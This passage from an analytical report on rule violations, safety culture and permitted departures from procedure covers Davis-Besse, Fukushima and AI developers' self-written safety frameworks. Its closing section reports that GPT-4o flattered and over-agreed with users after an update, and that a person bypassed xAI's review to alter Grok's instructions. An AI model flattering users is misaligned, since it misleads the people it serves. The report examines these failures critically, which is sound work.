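A company can reduce this conflict by treating a skipped check differently from a false record. Both break the procedure, but a manager can see that 200 cells are blank and have someone measure the pellets, whereas filling the cells with old figures hides the problem. It is reasonable to punish the false entry more severely, provided that the company accepts blank cells in practice. If a blank sheet delays a shipment and gets the shift into trouble, copying old figures will still seem easier.

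The same approach could cover people who come forward late. A company could promise not to dismiss anyone who reports their own false entries before an investigation starts, but could still dismiss those who keep hiding them. It would sometimes have to keep a worker who had deceived a customer for months. In return, managers might learn of the copying from the first shift that did it, before it spread to three other shifts.

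## Davis-Besse in 2002 and safety culture as a regulatory remedy

The NII blamed the false records at Sellafield on the lack of a proper safety culture, a term INSAG had introduced in its 1986 report on Chernobyl. The nuclear industry now usually uses the term when a whole organisation gives safety too little weight. In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where a supervisor had put off feed and bleed in 1985, found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid of the reactor vessel. False statements had helped the owner get the inspection delayed, and the NRC had rated it a good performer for years. Many people called this a failure of safety culture, though an assessment of the culture might not have found the hole sooner.

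### What INSAG meant by the term

INSAG did not define safety culture in 1986, and other writers soon used the term in different ways. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), known as INSAG-4, described it as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that makes safety an overriding priority and gives safety issues "the attention warranted by their significance". INSAG admitted there was no consensus on the term's meaning.

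In INSAG's account, managers provide a framework and staff respond to it. Managers should put safety before production when the two conflict, and should not base rewards on output alone or punish people in ways that encourage them to hide errors. Staff should question what they are doing, follow procedures, avoid shortcuts, and stop to think when something unexpected happens. INSAG considers obedience insufficient because people can follow a good procedure mechanically without noticing that something is wrong.

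Nobody can observe an attitude directly, so INSAG proposed looking for visible signs of it. It expected every organisation to reply, "But this is what we do already", so it supplied questions for managers to ask themselves. One question is whether staff follow procedures strictly even when they know a quicker method. INSAG also wanted an independent examination of any special test that could affect safety, which Dyatlov's change to the Chernobyl test never received.

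INSAG settled on safety culture as the remedy in INSAG-4, a year before it withdrew several of its accusations against the Chernobyl operators. The remedy remains fairly sound despite that correction because INSAG applied it to designers and regulators too. The RBMK's designers left the known danger of the control rods out of the operating procedures, which was as much a matter of safety culture as anything the night shift did.

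The idea then spread through international guidance. In 1996 the IAEA issued guidelines with indicators for assessing safety culture. In a foreword to *INSAG-15* (2002), the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, called workforce commitment as important as engineered safeguards and formal management systems. The IAEA's current requirements, GSR Part 2 (2016), extend INSAG's definition from nuclear plants to all issues of "protection and safety", according to ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019). Other industries adopted the term, but not always the definition. RSSB's *What is safety culture?*, written for Britain's railways, says there is still no universal definition or model, and that one version in use is "the way we do things around here".

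### ONR's guidance on leaders

ONR has turned part of the idea of safety culture into advice on judging managers. Its *Safety leadership*, last updated in February 2026, lists Chernobyl and Davis-Besse among the accidents to which poor leadership contributed. In ONR's SAFER model, an effective leader speaks about safety, acts safely, focuses on maintaining standards, engages others and recognises good behaviour.

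Several of ONR's expectations concern the motives for violations. Leaders should explain their decisions when safety conflicts with cost or the schedule, watch for departures from standards, and give credit to people who report their own mistakes. The company should consider these behaviours when it promotes people. In line with GSR Part 2, ONR also expects both the company and outsiders to assess safety leadership periodically. It reminds inspectors that directors cannot escape liability for a safety offence by deliberately staying ignorant of the circumstances behind it.

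ONR first issued the guide in April 2022, after its chief inspector reported shortfalls in leadership across the industry. *Safety leadership* (Shaw, 2022) explains that inspectors can use interviews, focus groups, observation and documents to find out how often and how consistently leaders behave in these ways. ONR tells inspectors not to treat the model as a checklist or a scoring system. An assessment therefore produces a judgement about a company's leaders rather than a number that an analyst could put into a risk model.

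### Acid on the reactor vessel

*Nuclear Regulation* (2004), by the congressional auditors now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives the fullest account of the NRC's part in the Davis-Besse case. The reactor vessel's lid, called the vessel head, was a steel dome 5.5 metres across and 15 cm thick, with 69 nozzles running through it, most of them for control rods. The cooling water contained boric acid, which helps control the chain reaction. Water that leaks from a hot reactor usually flashes to steam and leaves dry, harmless crystals, but if it stays liquid, the acid can quickly eat through carbon steel.

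At Davis-Besse, water leaked through a cracked nozzle and the acid removed the full thickness of the steel beside it. Only a stainless steel lining about 5 mm thick remained. The lining was not meant to hold the pressure, and it had bulged and begun to crack. If it had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water, and only the backup systems could have kept the core from melting. The NRC's preliminary estimate was that the head would have lasted another 2 to 13 months. Its inspectors concluded that the corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years, although the plant had produced several signs of it:

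| Sign | What the company did | How the NRC saw it |
|---|---|---|
| After a repair in 1999, unexplained leakage stayed at 2.5 to 4 times its earlier level | Continued to operate | Well within the limit |
| Boric acid clogged the air coolers | Cleaned them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, as routine maintenance | Not important enough for extra inspections |
| Rust particles collected in the radiation monitors' filters | Tried to find the source | A "distraction to plant personnel" |
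| Rust-coloured acid covered part of the vessel head in 2000 | Recorded that it had cleaned the head, but had not finished | The company would deal with it |

The NRC allowed up to one gallon a minute of unidentified leakage. The company later calculated that the leak beside the hole was about 0.025 gallons a minute, a fortieth of that limit. The rules also forbade any leak from the reactor vessel, but showing that the plant was breaking that rule required shutting it down to look.

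GAO describes a company that put production first. It restarted the plant after shutdowns even though some valves and control rod mechanisms were leaking. Staff removed only as much acid from the head as the restart schedule allowed. For more than ten years, the company put off a modification that would have given inspectors better access to the nozzles, mainly because of the cost. Repeatedly cleaning the coolers without finding the leak is a clear case of normalization of deviance.

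### Seven more weeks of operation

In spring 2001, inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around several nozzles, which might eventually have made one break off. That August the NRC asked the owners of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why it was safe to wait. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until the plant's refuelling shutdown at the end of March.

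NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant. In late November, FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February, to run the reactor slightly cooler until then, and to assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle blew out. The NRC accepted. One of its officials regarded the measures as "window dressing", but staff thought the operator would reduce the risk significantly.

The promise about the operator was a human-based safety claim, and NRC staff misunderstood it. They believed the operator would have no other duties, but FirstEnergy meant to add the task to someone's normal work. The NRC's chairman later said that his staff had quickly cleared up the misunderstanding and that it had not affected their risk assessment. If so, the staff gave no credit in that assessment to the one measure they thought important.

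That calculation multiplied two figures. The NRC estimated that a cracked nozzle would cause a loss of cooling water once in 50 years of operation, and FirstEnergy estimated that such an accident would damage the core about once in 370 cases. The added frequency of core damage was

0.02 per year × 0.0027 = 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ per year,

or about once in 18,500 years. This roughly doubled the plant's existing risk. It was also more than five times the increase at which NRC guidance would normally rule out a change to a plant's licence. NRC officials argued that it would last only seven weeks, and that they had accepted much higher risks elsewhere.

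GAO's consultants thought the figure was too low because it left out corrosion of the vessel head. As at Chernobyl, the missing information was already on record. An internal NRC memo of December 1994 had concluded that a leaking nozzle could corrode the head, but that the damage would take at least six to nine years to become dangerous. The calculation also omitted the chance that the company's information was false.

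FirstEnergy had sent the NRC five letters arguing that its past inspections were good enough. In 2006 it admitted that the government could prove that employees had knowingly made false statements to keep the plant running, according to the Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006). Prosecutors also charged two former employees and a former contractor, alleging that they had falsely claimed to have completed corrosion checks and to have inspected parts of the head that could not be inspected.

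Knowingly giving a regulator false information to keep a plant running is a violation under ONR's definition. An analyst reviewing the operators' tasks one by one would probably have missed it, because it took place in the company's correspondence.

### Did cost influence the regulator?

The NRC's inspector general, who investigates the agency independently, concluded that the NRC allowed the delay largely to reduce the financial effect on the owner (NRC Office of the Inspector General, *Semiannual Report to the U.S. Congress*, 2003). The inspector general also found that staff were reluctant to act without absolute proof of a problem.

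In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, NRC chairman Meserve (2003) replied that the commissioners unanimously rejected the finding about cost. He said the agency considers the burden on a company only after it is satisfied about safety, and that its expert staff had unanimously agreed that the cracks posed no significant safety concern before mid-February. The inspection then found cracks of the size and type the staff had predicted. He called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to judge the decision by corrosion that nobody at the NRC knew about.

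Meserve is right that the hole does not show that the staff misjudged the cracks. But the commissioners accepted that staff should have recorded their reasons at the time, and without that record outsiders cannot settle the argument about motive. GAO found nothing in the NRC's files to support or refute the claim about cost. The NRC did not send the company a written assessment until December 2002, a year after the decision and nine months after workers found the hole.

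The inspector general's criticism of the deadline is easier to assess because both sides agreed on the facts. The NRC had chosen 31 December to give plants five months to prepare and had not based the date on any calculation about cracks. Staff then could not explain why 1 January would be more dangerous. Almost any time limit is open to the same objection, including the limits on safety system bypasses. A regulator that accepts the objection each time can end up allowing a long delay through a series of short extensions, none of which looks dangerous.

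### The price of the delay

FirstEnergy agreed to pay $28 million in penalties, restitution and community projects in return for deferred prosecution. The company had already received a civil penalty of $5.45 million in April 2005, at the time the largest fine in American nuclear history, according to the Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006).

The Department of Justice said the penalty reflected the revenue the company had gained by misleading the NRC. GAO's figures support this. During a routine shutdown in 2000, FirstEnergy would have spent about $23 million on replacement electricity over 42 days, so 47 extra days of operation were worth roughly $26 million. A fine of about that size cancels the gain if the authorities always discover the deception, but leaves the company ahead on average if they discover it half the time.

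The damage itself cost FirstEnergy far more, about $640 million for the two-year shutdown and the preparations for restarting. That sum should have been a strong reason to inspect early, but only for managers who thought the vessel head might be corroding.

### Would a culture assessment have found the hole?

In 1998 the NRC's commissioners considered having inspectors assess the quality of a plant's management directly, but decided to infer it from the plant's performance and stopped funding work on better methods. From 2000 the NRC gave plants colour-coded ratings, and Davis-Besse received only green, the best rating, until workers found the hole.

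GAO recommended that the NRC develop a way to assess safety culture, as Canada, Finland and Britain already did in various forms. The NRC refused because it thought such assessments were subjective and would involve it in running the companies. GAO answered that the NRC could watch for trends without telling companies how to organise their plants. The regulator's role has been one of the most debated questions about safety culture, according to *From nuclear safety to railway safety culture* (2018). The NRC did add safety culture to its reactor oversight in 2006.

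One criticism is that people diagnose a poor culture only after something has gone wrong. GAO's examples of putting production before safety are persuasive partly because the reader knows about the hole. Before 2002, an assessor might have seen a hard-working maintenance team that kept the coolers clean. Some of INSAG's indicators could also have misled the assessor. INSAG suggested tracking a plant's availability and how often it shuts down unexpectedly, and a company can improve both for several years by putting off repairs.

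Much of the evidence was available in advance. An assessor could have counted the 28 cleanings and asked why the modification was ten years late, but probably would not have needed the idea of safety culture to do so. The resident inspectors knew about the acid and the rust but did not realise their significance. An inspector who understood boric acid could have recognised the danger without judging the company's attitudes.

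The NRC took that approach after the incident, with training on boric acid and much more thorough examinations of vessel heads. GAO thought severe corrosion of a vessel head was unlikely to recur soon, but that the same weaknesses could lead to a different incident. That remaining risk is the best argument for looking at culture as well. Training on boric acid helps inspectors find boric acid damage, but a company that routinely puts off awkward repairs may next neglect a pump or a cable.

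### Does a good culture predict good performance?

ONR says that evidence supports each part of the SAFER model, and Shaw cites some of it. In one study, rewarding a roofing crew with extra breaks improved its compliance with safety rules. Other studies covered construction companies and health care staff. These studies are reasonable evidence that managers influence everyday behaviour, but much weaker evidence about reactor accidents, because a company can be good at preventing falls and burns and still let its reactor vessel corrode.

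The link between safety culture and safety performance is difficult to test at nuclear plants because there are few of them. The United States had 65 nuclear sites in 2004. If researchers surveyed staff at all 65 and compared the scores with a measure of safety performance, they would need a correlation of about 0.24 for statistical significance at the usual level. A correlation of that size accounts for only 6 per cent of the variation between sites. If they found 0.3, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.51. Good performance could also raise the survey scores, since people at a plant with few problems are likely to think well of its managers.

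Surveys also depend on what staff know and are willing to say. In November 2003, after more than a year of efforts to improve safety culture at Davis-Besse, about 17 per cent of workers still believed that management cared more about cost and schedule than about safety and quality. The NRC allowed the plant to restart in March 2004 on condition that outsiders assessed its safety culture every year for five years.

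The NRC's own results show how much a survey's findings can differ from an investigation's. In the same half-yearly report, the agency's inspector general criticised the decision on Davis-Besse and published a survey of safety culture within the NRC. Scores had improved in almost every category since 1998, and most were above national benchmarks. Staff saw themselves as dedicated to safety, and they probably were, but they had still approved a delay on the basis of false information and kept poor records of their reasons.

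Even a fairly accurate assessment would raise many false alarms. Suppose, with invented figures, that one of the 65 sites has a serious hidden problem, and that an assessment flags 80 per cent of such sites but also 10 per cent of healthy ones. On average it would flag 6.4 healthy sites for every 0.8 with the problem, so only one flagged site in nine would have it. A flag would therefore be weak grounds for closing a plant, but it would justify inspecting the vessel head.

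### Culture as a common cause

For a safety case, the most important criticism of safety culture is that it cannot be used to justify a human error probability (HEP). The Nuclear Energy Agency's specialists regarded the link between culture and human reliability as an unsolved problem, and nothing at Davis-Besse suggests a way to calculate it. A company that claimed a lower HEP because its staff had answered a questionnaire well would have very little evidence for the claim.

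Supporters can reply that culture matters because it affects many tasks at once. At Davis-Besse, the cleaning of the head, the search for the leak, the modification and the letters to the NRC involved different people and procedures. A task-by-task analysis would have treated them as separate safeguards, but they all depended on the company's willingness to lose production, and they failed together.

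An analyst can test how much a safety case depends on its managers without measuring safety culture. The analyst lists the commitments in the case that the company would lose output or money by honouring, such as a promise to shut down when a leak appears, then recalculates the risk on the assumption that managers who neglect one will neglect them all. If the calculated risk is much higher, the company needs a safeguard that does not depend on the same managers, such as automatic leak detection or an inspection date that only the regulator can change.

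Evidence about culture is also more useful for reducing credit than for increasing it. If a company has put off repairs for years because of cost, that is a good reason to doubt its claim that staff will stop the plant when the rules require it. Good ratings are a much weaker reason to believe the claim, since Davis-Besse had them while acid was eating through the vessel head.

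## Fukushima in 2011 and departures from orders and procedures in an emergency

Most of the rules in the earlier cases would have protected the plant if people had followed them. In a severe accident, a rule may no longer suit the situation, and an order may come from someone who knows less than the people on site. Three decisions during the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan in March 2011 show how hard it can be to tell when to obey. Operators at Unit 1 kept to a limit on how fast they could cool the reactor, and minutes later lost the ability to cool it. The site superintendent kept seawater flowing into the same reactor after his company had decided to stop the flow. At Unit 3, operators shut down an emergency pump before its replacement was working.

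### The cooling limit at Unit 1

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) was running three of the plant's six reactors when a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck at 14:46 on 11 March. The reactors shut down automatically, and diesel generators took over from the damaged power lines. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami that ran up to 14 or 15 metres flooded the site, which was protected against 5.5 metres. Only one generator, at Unit 6, kept working, according to the IAEA's 2015 report on the accident. Units 1 and 2 also lost their battery power, and with it almost every reading in the control room. TEPCO had no procedure for a total loss of instruments.

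Unit 1 had two isolation condensers, which turn steam from the reactor back into water and return it. Both started automatically after the earthquake and cooled the reactor very quickly. The plant's operating limits restricted cooling to 55 °C an hour because faster cooling stresses the steel vessel, so the operators stopped both condensers at 15:03. Between 15:17 and 15:34 they turned one of them on and off three times to keep the pressure steady.

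The tsunami arrived two minutes later, while the condenser was off. The crew had followed the procedure and had little reason to doubt that they could turn it back on. At 15:31, forecasters had raised their estimate of the wave's height to 10 metres, but even a crew that heard this would have had to guess that the water would disable both the generators and the batteries.

The nuclear engineer Tadashi Narabayashi argues that the accident would soon have ended if a condenser had kept operating. But the condenser might have stopped even if operators had left it on, because its valves closed automatically when their control circuits lost battery power. Operators later found that a steam valve they had left open before the flood had closed in this way. If they had ignored the cooling limit, the return valve would probably have closed too, although the reactor would have been somewhat cooler by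 then. TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* (2012) adds that the final position of each valve depended on which power supplies failed first, so nobody can be certain.

A later decision about the condenser may have mattered more. Some indicator lamps came back on that evening, and at 18:18 the operators reopened the valves. They saw a little steam, which soon stopped. They doubted that the condenser was sound, so they closed one of the valves again at 18:25. They did not tell the emergency centre, where the superintendent was directing the response. Shortly before a press conference at 03:06 the next morning, a TEPCO managing director still believed that the condenser was working.

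The water gauge was misleading as well. The government's Investigation Committee explains that it compares the pressure of the water in the reactor with that of a separate column of water. Heat had probably boiled away part of that column, which would make the gauge read too high. At 21:19 it showed water 20 cm above the fuel, although the plant's engineers had estimated at 17:15 that the water would fall to the top of the fuel within an hour.

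TEPCO maintains that the confusion about the condenser caused no delay, because staff were already preparing to inject water and to release pressure from the containment. The superintendent had ordered them at 17:12 to consider using fire engines, but according to the IAEA they took no specific action on this until early the next morning, when the teams had settled who was responsible. People who thought the reactor still had some cooling would have found it easier to accept that delay.

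### Seawater and the instruction to wait

By the afternoon of 12 March, workers had pumped about 80 cubic metres of fresh water towards the Unit 1 reactor and almost emptied the fire tanks. At 14:54 the site superintendent, Masao Yoshida, ordered them to use seawater. A hydrogen explosion then wrecked the hoses, and seawater did not start to flow until 19:04.

At 19:25 TEPCO's representative at the Prime Minister's office told head office and the plant that the Prime Minister, Naoto Kan, had not yet approved the seawater injection. Kan wanted an assurance that the seawater would not restart the chain reaction. Head office and the plant discussed this and decided to suspend the injection, according to TEPCO's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station Unit Seawater Injection Timeline and Discontinuance* (2011). The representative expected only a short pause. Yoshida kept injecting seawater because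 he thought nothing else was as important for limiting the accident.

The superintendent may not have broken a rule. TEPCO's arrangements gave him authority over emergency measures, and the company's president had approved the switch to seawater at about noon. The industry minister had also issued a legal order for the injection, which the plant learned of by teleconference at about 18:05. The instruction to wait therefore conflicted with that order and with TEPCO's own division of responsibilities. TEPCO later conceded that head office had confused the work on site by putting an outsider's opinion before the superintendent's judgement.

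Yoshida also had good technical grounds, because the reactor had just gone nearly four hours without any water. Kan's worry about a chain reaction was reasonable, but adding boric acid to the seawater could address it without stopping the flow, and workers began doing so after 20:45.

But his decision probably made little difference to the reactor. If the engineers' estimate was right, the water had fallen to the top of the fuel about 25 hours before seawater injection began. In May, workers refilled the gauge's pipes and found that the water level was below the core. The IAEA calls this the first firm evidence that the reactor vessel had failed.

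The flow was also too small. The fire engines had pumped about 31 cubic metres of seawater by midnight, or roughly 6 cubic metres an hour. By a rough estimate, the fuel was still producing 6 or 7 MW of heat, enough to boil away 8 to 10 cubic metres an hour. Some of the seawater also never reached the reactor, because branches in the pipes diverted it to pump seals and other equipment. TEPCO's *Report on the survey and study results of unconfirmed and unexplained events* later examined, among other questions, why the fire engines had cooled the reactors so poorly.

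On 14 March, Unit 1 lost its seawater supply anyway. The pit that supplied it ran low, workers saved the remaining water for Unit 3, and an explosion there damaged the hoses. The interruption lasted 19 hours, probably far longer than the pause head office intended. Yoshida could not have known most of this at 19:25 on 12 March, and his decision was sound given what he knew.

### The pump at Unit 3

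Unit 3 kept some battery power after the flood, so its operators could still control a few systems. At 12:35 on 12 March, after a smaller cooling system had failed, the high pressure coolant injection system started automatically. This large emergency pump ran on steam from the reactor and used so much that the reactor's pressure fell from more than 7 megapascals (MPa), about 70 times atmospheric pressure, to about 1 MPa by the evening. The pump's turbine then slowed to below the minimum speed in its manual.

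The pump should have stopped automatically once the pressure dropped below 0.8 MPa. At 02:30 on 13 March the pressure was 0.79 MPa and the pump was still running. The operators feared that the turbine would break and release radioactive steam outside the containment. With the agreement of some staff at the emergency centre, they decided to stop the pump and use a diesel fire pump instead. The fire pump could work only at low pressure, so they planned to keep the pressure low by opening the reactor's relief valves.

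The operators stopped the emergency pump at 02:42, but the relief valves did not open. The reactor's pressure rose from 0.68 MPa to 0.87 MPa by 03:00, above the fire pump's maximum of 0.71 MPa. The operators tried to restart the emergency pump but failed, probably because the batteries were running down. By 04:30 the reactor's pressure had passed 7 MPa. According to the Government of Japan, no water went into the reactor for 6 hours and 43 minutes.

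The operators had some reason to trust the valves. The indicator lamps, which used the same power supply as the valves, were lit. TEPCO also points out that a valve needed only 8.5 watts, while the oil pump that had been running with the emergency pump needed 5,600. The IAEA thinks the batteries could still light the lamps but not move the valves. The operators also had no way to call the colleagues who were connecting the fire pump to the reactor, so they assumed without confirmation that the work was finished.

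Nobody told Yoshida about the decision. TEPCO argues that the shift supervisor had the authority to make it and that everyone had already agreed on the general plan. A subcommittee of the Science Council of Japan (2014) thought it wrong to leave the decision to the supervisor without enough support, and found that staff had not adequately checked whether the fire pump could take over. In other slides, the Science Council of Japan (2014) asks whether the low pressure was an urgent danger, and whether the operators could have tried the relief valves before stopping the pump. Trying the valves first would have exposed the fault while the pump was still running.

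The shutdown may have reduced cooling less than one would expect from the long gap. According to TEPCO, the pump's outlet pressure had fallen to that of the reactor, so the pump was no longer delivering water. But it was still drawing off steam, which helped keep the reactor pressure low enough for the fire pump. After the shutdown, the fire pump could have worked without the relief valves for only a few minutes.

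### Correct violations and mistaken compliance

In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, Reason classifies behaviour partly by whether the rule suited the situation. When the rule is wrong, breaking it can be a "correct violation" and following it is "mistaken compliance". When no rule exists, people can only improvise, correctly or mistakenly.

In Reason's account of the Piper Alpha oil platform, gathering in the accommodation block as instructed was mistaken compliance. The divers who disobeyed and used a rope and ladder to reach a rescue boat committed a correct violation.

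Yoshida's decision is close to a correct violation, if an instruction from head office counts as a rule. Stopping the condenser looks like mistaken compliance only to someone who knows the flood was coming. The cooling limit was a sensible rule at 15:34, and breaking it would probably not have saved the condenser.

Unit 3 fits Reason's categories less well. The operators followed the pump's manual when they stopped it, and did what the automatic control should have done. A broken turbine might have released radioactive steam, so the NRC's view that an emergency pump should keep running even at the risk of damaging it is not enough to show that they should have left it on. Their mistake was to stop one source of water before testing the next, which they could have avoided without breaking any rule.

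### Permission to depart from the rules

American regulations allow for correct violations. Under 10 CFR 50.54(x), a nuclear company may take reasonable action that departs from its licence conditions or technical specifications, which set the plant's operating limits. It may do so only in an emergency, when it must act immediately to protect public health and safety and sees no permitted action that would give equivalent or adequate protection. Under 50.54(y), the action needs at least a licensed senior operator's approval beforehand. The company must report any such departure from its technical specifications to the NRC within an hour.

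This rule would have helped little with the Fukushima decisions. Before the flood, the Unit 1 crew faced no emergency that required faster cooling. At Unit 3, a senior operator could perhaps have approved running the pump outside its limits, but would still have had to judge how likely the turbine was to break. Yoshida's dispute was with his own head office, whereas the rule covers departures from a licence.

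Yoshida needed a chain of command that worked under pressure. TEPCO had one on paper, but the French nuclear safety institute IRSN (2015) found that decentralised command can be hard to maintain, especially in a long crisis, even when emergency procedures provide for it.

The nearest British provisions are Licence Conditions 11 and 23. Condition 11 requires a company to have adequate arrangements for accidents and emergencies, which can set out in advance who may decide what. Under Condition 23, ONR can agree to suspend an operating rule, but a crew with minutes to act may not have time to ask. Neither condition gives the senior person on shift the explicit permission that the American rule does. A British crew that broke an operating limit to cool a reactor would probably have to rely on its emergency instructions, and afterwards on ONR's discretion over enforcement.

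### When does discretion make a plant safer?

A company that forbids all departures gives up a real defence, because nobody may then correct a procedure that is wrong for the situation. A company that allows them accepts that crews will sometimes abandon a good procedure. Let *q* be the share of emergencies in which the procedure is wrong, and *g* the chance that a crew free to depart from it then saves the situation. Let *b* be the chance that the crew abandons a good procedure and causes a failure that the procedure would have prevented. Allowing departures reduces the overall risk if

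*qg* > (1 − *q*)*b*.

Reason's impression is that the very best trouble-shooters are right about half the time and that everyone else does much worse, so *g* = 0.5 is optimistic. With that value, the two effects cancel out at these rates:

| How often the procedure is wrong | Rate of harmful departures that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|
| 1 emergency in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 |
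| 1 in 10 | 1 in 18 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |

For a familiar fault with a well-tested procedure, even rare bad departures do more harm than the good ones prevent. In a flooded plant without instruments, the procedure is much more likely to be wrong, and discretion is worth having even if crews often misuse it. This supports the American approach, which allows departures only in emergencies with no obvious permitted alternative. Dyatlov's change to the Chernobyl test would not have qualified, since he could have cancelled the test. But the crew has to judge which kind of situation it is in, and at Unit 1 the people in charge did not know for hours that the condenser had stopped.

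### Can a safety case take credit for improvisation?

Resilience engineers are right that people's ability to adapt can save a plant. But a safety case that takes credit for this ability needs evidence that the improvised method will work and that people will finish in time. The use of fire engines at Fukushima shows how difficult it would be to provide that evidence.

TEPCO had put three fire engines at the plant by February 2010, but its accident plans did not include using them to cool a reactor. Workers had to clear a route, force open shutters and find the inlet in the turbine building. Water began to flow towards Unit 1 at about 04:00 on 12 March, 12 and a half hours after the plant lost power. It came from a single truck that carried about a tonne of water and had to keep going back to refill. The written procedures for connecting fire engines were for fighting fires and flooding the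 containment, so nobody had checked where the water would go if someone tried to send it to the core.

Releasing pressure from the Unit 1 containment also took 14 and a half hours from Yoshida's first order. The instructions had been written for valves with electricity and compressed air. High radiation limited each worker to 17 minutes in the area, and one team had to turn back. Workers finally opened the valve with a portable air compressor. Both improvisations succeeded in a narrow sense, but they did not save the core.

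Suppose, with invented figures, that a crew thinks of such a method in time on 80 per cent of occasions, gets the equipment working on half of those, and gets enough water to the core on half of the remainder. The chance of success is

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2,

so the method would reduce the calculated frequency of core damage by only a fifth. All three inputs would be guesses, because nobody can rehearse a method that nobody has thought of yet.

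A company can get more credit for a method by planning it in advance. It can buy the pumps, fit the connections, measure how much water arrives and time crews doing the job. Analysts can then estimate an ordinary human error probability for the job. The company can still leave its staff free to improvise beyond the plan, without claiming that this lowers the risk.

### Which departures people remember

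Reason observes that in war people usually judge whether a deviation was correct by the outcome of the battle. Admiral Nelson ignored an order to break off the Battle of Copenhagen and won. General Lee broke a basic rule of war at Chancellorsville by splitting his army in front of a larger one, and he also won. If either had lost, his decision would probably be a standard example of recklessness.

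People tend to call a departure from procedure improvisation when it helps and a violation when it fails, which distorts estimates of how often improvisation works. Suppose crews depart from procedure in 20 emergencies and this helps in 10. If people call all 10 successes improvisation but call 8 of the failures violations, anyone who later counts the improvisations will find that 10 out of 12 worked, even though only half of the departures helped.

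The Fukushima decisions are open to the same distortion. If the relief valves at Unit 3 had opened, stopping the pump might now look like good judgement by a crew that acted before the turbine broke. The better criticism is that the operators could have tested the valves first, which was already true at 02:42. The American requirement to report a departure within an hour also helps to correct the record, because the company often has to report before anyone knows how the emergency will end.

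## Release pressure and overridden checks at AI developers in 2025 and 2026

Nuclear companies work under licences that a regulator grants and enforces, whereas the companies that develop the most advanced AI models work mostly under safety rules they wrote themselves and can rewrite. In 2025 and 2026, critics accused several of these AI companies of overriding their own checks or interpreting their own rules too loosely. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is the only one where someone clearly broke a rule.

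### What developers promise

A developer's main safety rules are in its safety framework, a published document that lists dangerous abilities a model might acquire and the safeguards it would then need. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its framework the Preparedness Framework. A model with "High" capability in an area such as cybersecurity needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders make the final decision, and a board committee oversees them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy, overseen by its co-founder Sam McCandlish. Nobody outside these companies has to approve an exception, whereas a British nuclear company needs ONR's agreement to suspend an approved operating rule.

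A model can reach the public without a safeguard because someone broke the rule requiring it, either by error or in a deliberate violation. The safeguard may also be missing because someone with authority granted an exception, as with an authorised bypass at a reactor, because the company had already changed the rule, or because the rule left the decision to someone's judgement. Only the first case is non-compliance, but the public may be equally exposed in all of them.

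### Grok's altered instructions

xAI's chatbot, Grok, works from a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that it receives along with each user's question. On 14 May 2025 it began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* gives the example of a user who asked about a baseball player's salary. xAI explained that at about 3:15 that morning someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. In the statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, the company added that the change broke its internal policies and that its review process for prompts "was circumvented".

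xAI itself described this as a breach of a rule. The company did not name the person or give a motive, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was a well-meant violation or sabotage. Users noticed the change from Grok's answers. xAI took more than a day to respond to reporters.

Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports a similar incident in February, when Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Musk and President Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without approval. He said the employee had thought the change would help, which would make it an ordinary violation by someone trying to fix a problem quickly. The February change also showed xAI, three months before the May incident, that one person could alter the prompt alone.

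After the May incident, xAI promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, to monitor Grok's answers around the clock and to publish its prompts. Compulsory review could work like an interlock if staff have no other way to change the prompt. Publication is more like a bypass register. Someone who evades review may also leave the published copy unchanged, and users would again have to detect the change from Grok's answers.

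In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler, and xAI removed a directive telling the chatbot not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) quotes a specialist who thought that changes to Grok had encouraged the toxic answers. This time the directive appears to have been xAI's own, so adding it was a judgement the rules allowed. Compulsory review would have kept the directive out only if the reviewers had seen the danger.

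### The testers who thought GPT-4o felt wrong

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. It began to withdraw the update three days later because the model had begun flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

In a longer account, OpenAI explained how the update had passed its checks. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly mention sycophancy. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of their impressions but decided to launch, and later called this the wrong decision. ISPR's *Perils of presence* describes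 the decision as overriding the experts in favour of enthusiastic general users.

No rule gave the testers a veto, so this too was a judgement the rules allowed. OpenAI can fairly reply that the doubts were vague, that the measurements were favourable, and that a company that stopped for every vague doubt would seldom release anything. But the measurements were weaker evidence than they seemed, because none of the automated tests looked for sycophancy. The A/B tests measured whether users liked the model, and people often like being flattered. OpenAI had also trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which pushed it further towards flattery. The testers were therefore the check most likely to catch the fault.

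OpenAI afterwards promised to treat behavioural problems, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. The public knows about the testers' misgivings because OpenAI disclosed them. Users could see that the model was sycophantic, but not that anyone had raised doubts before the launch.

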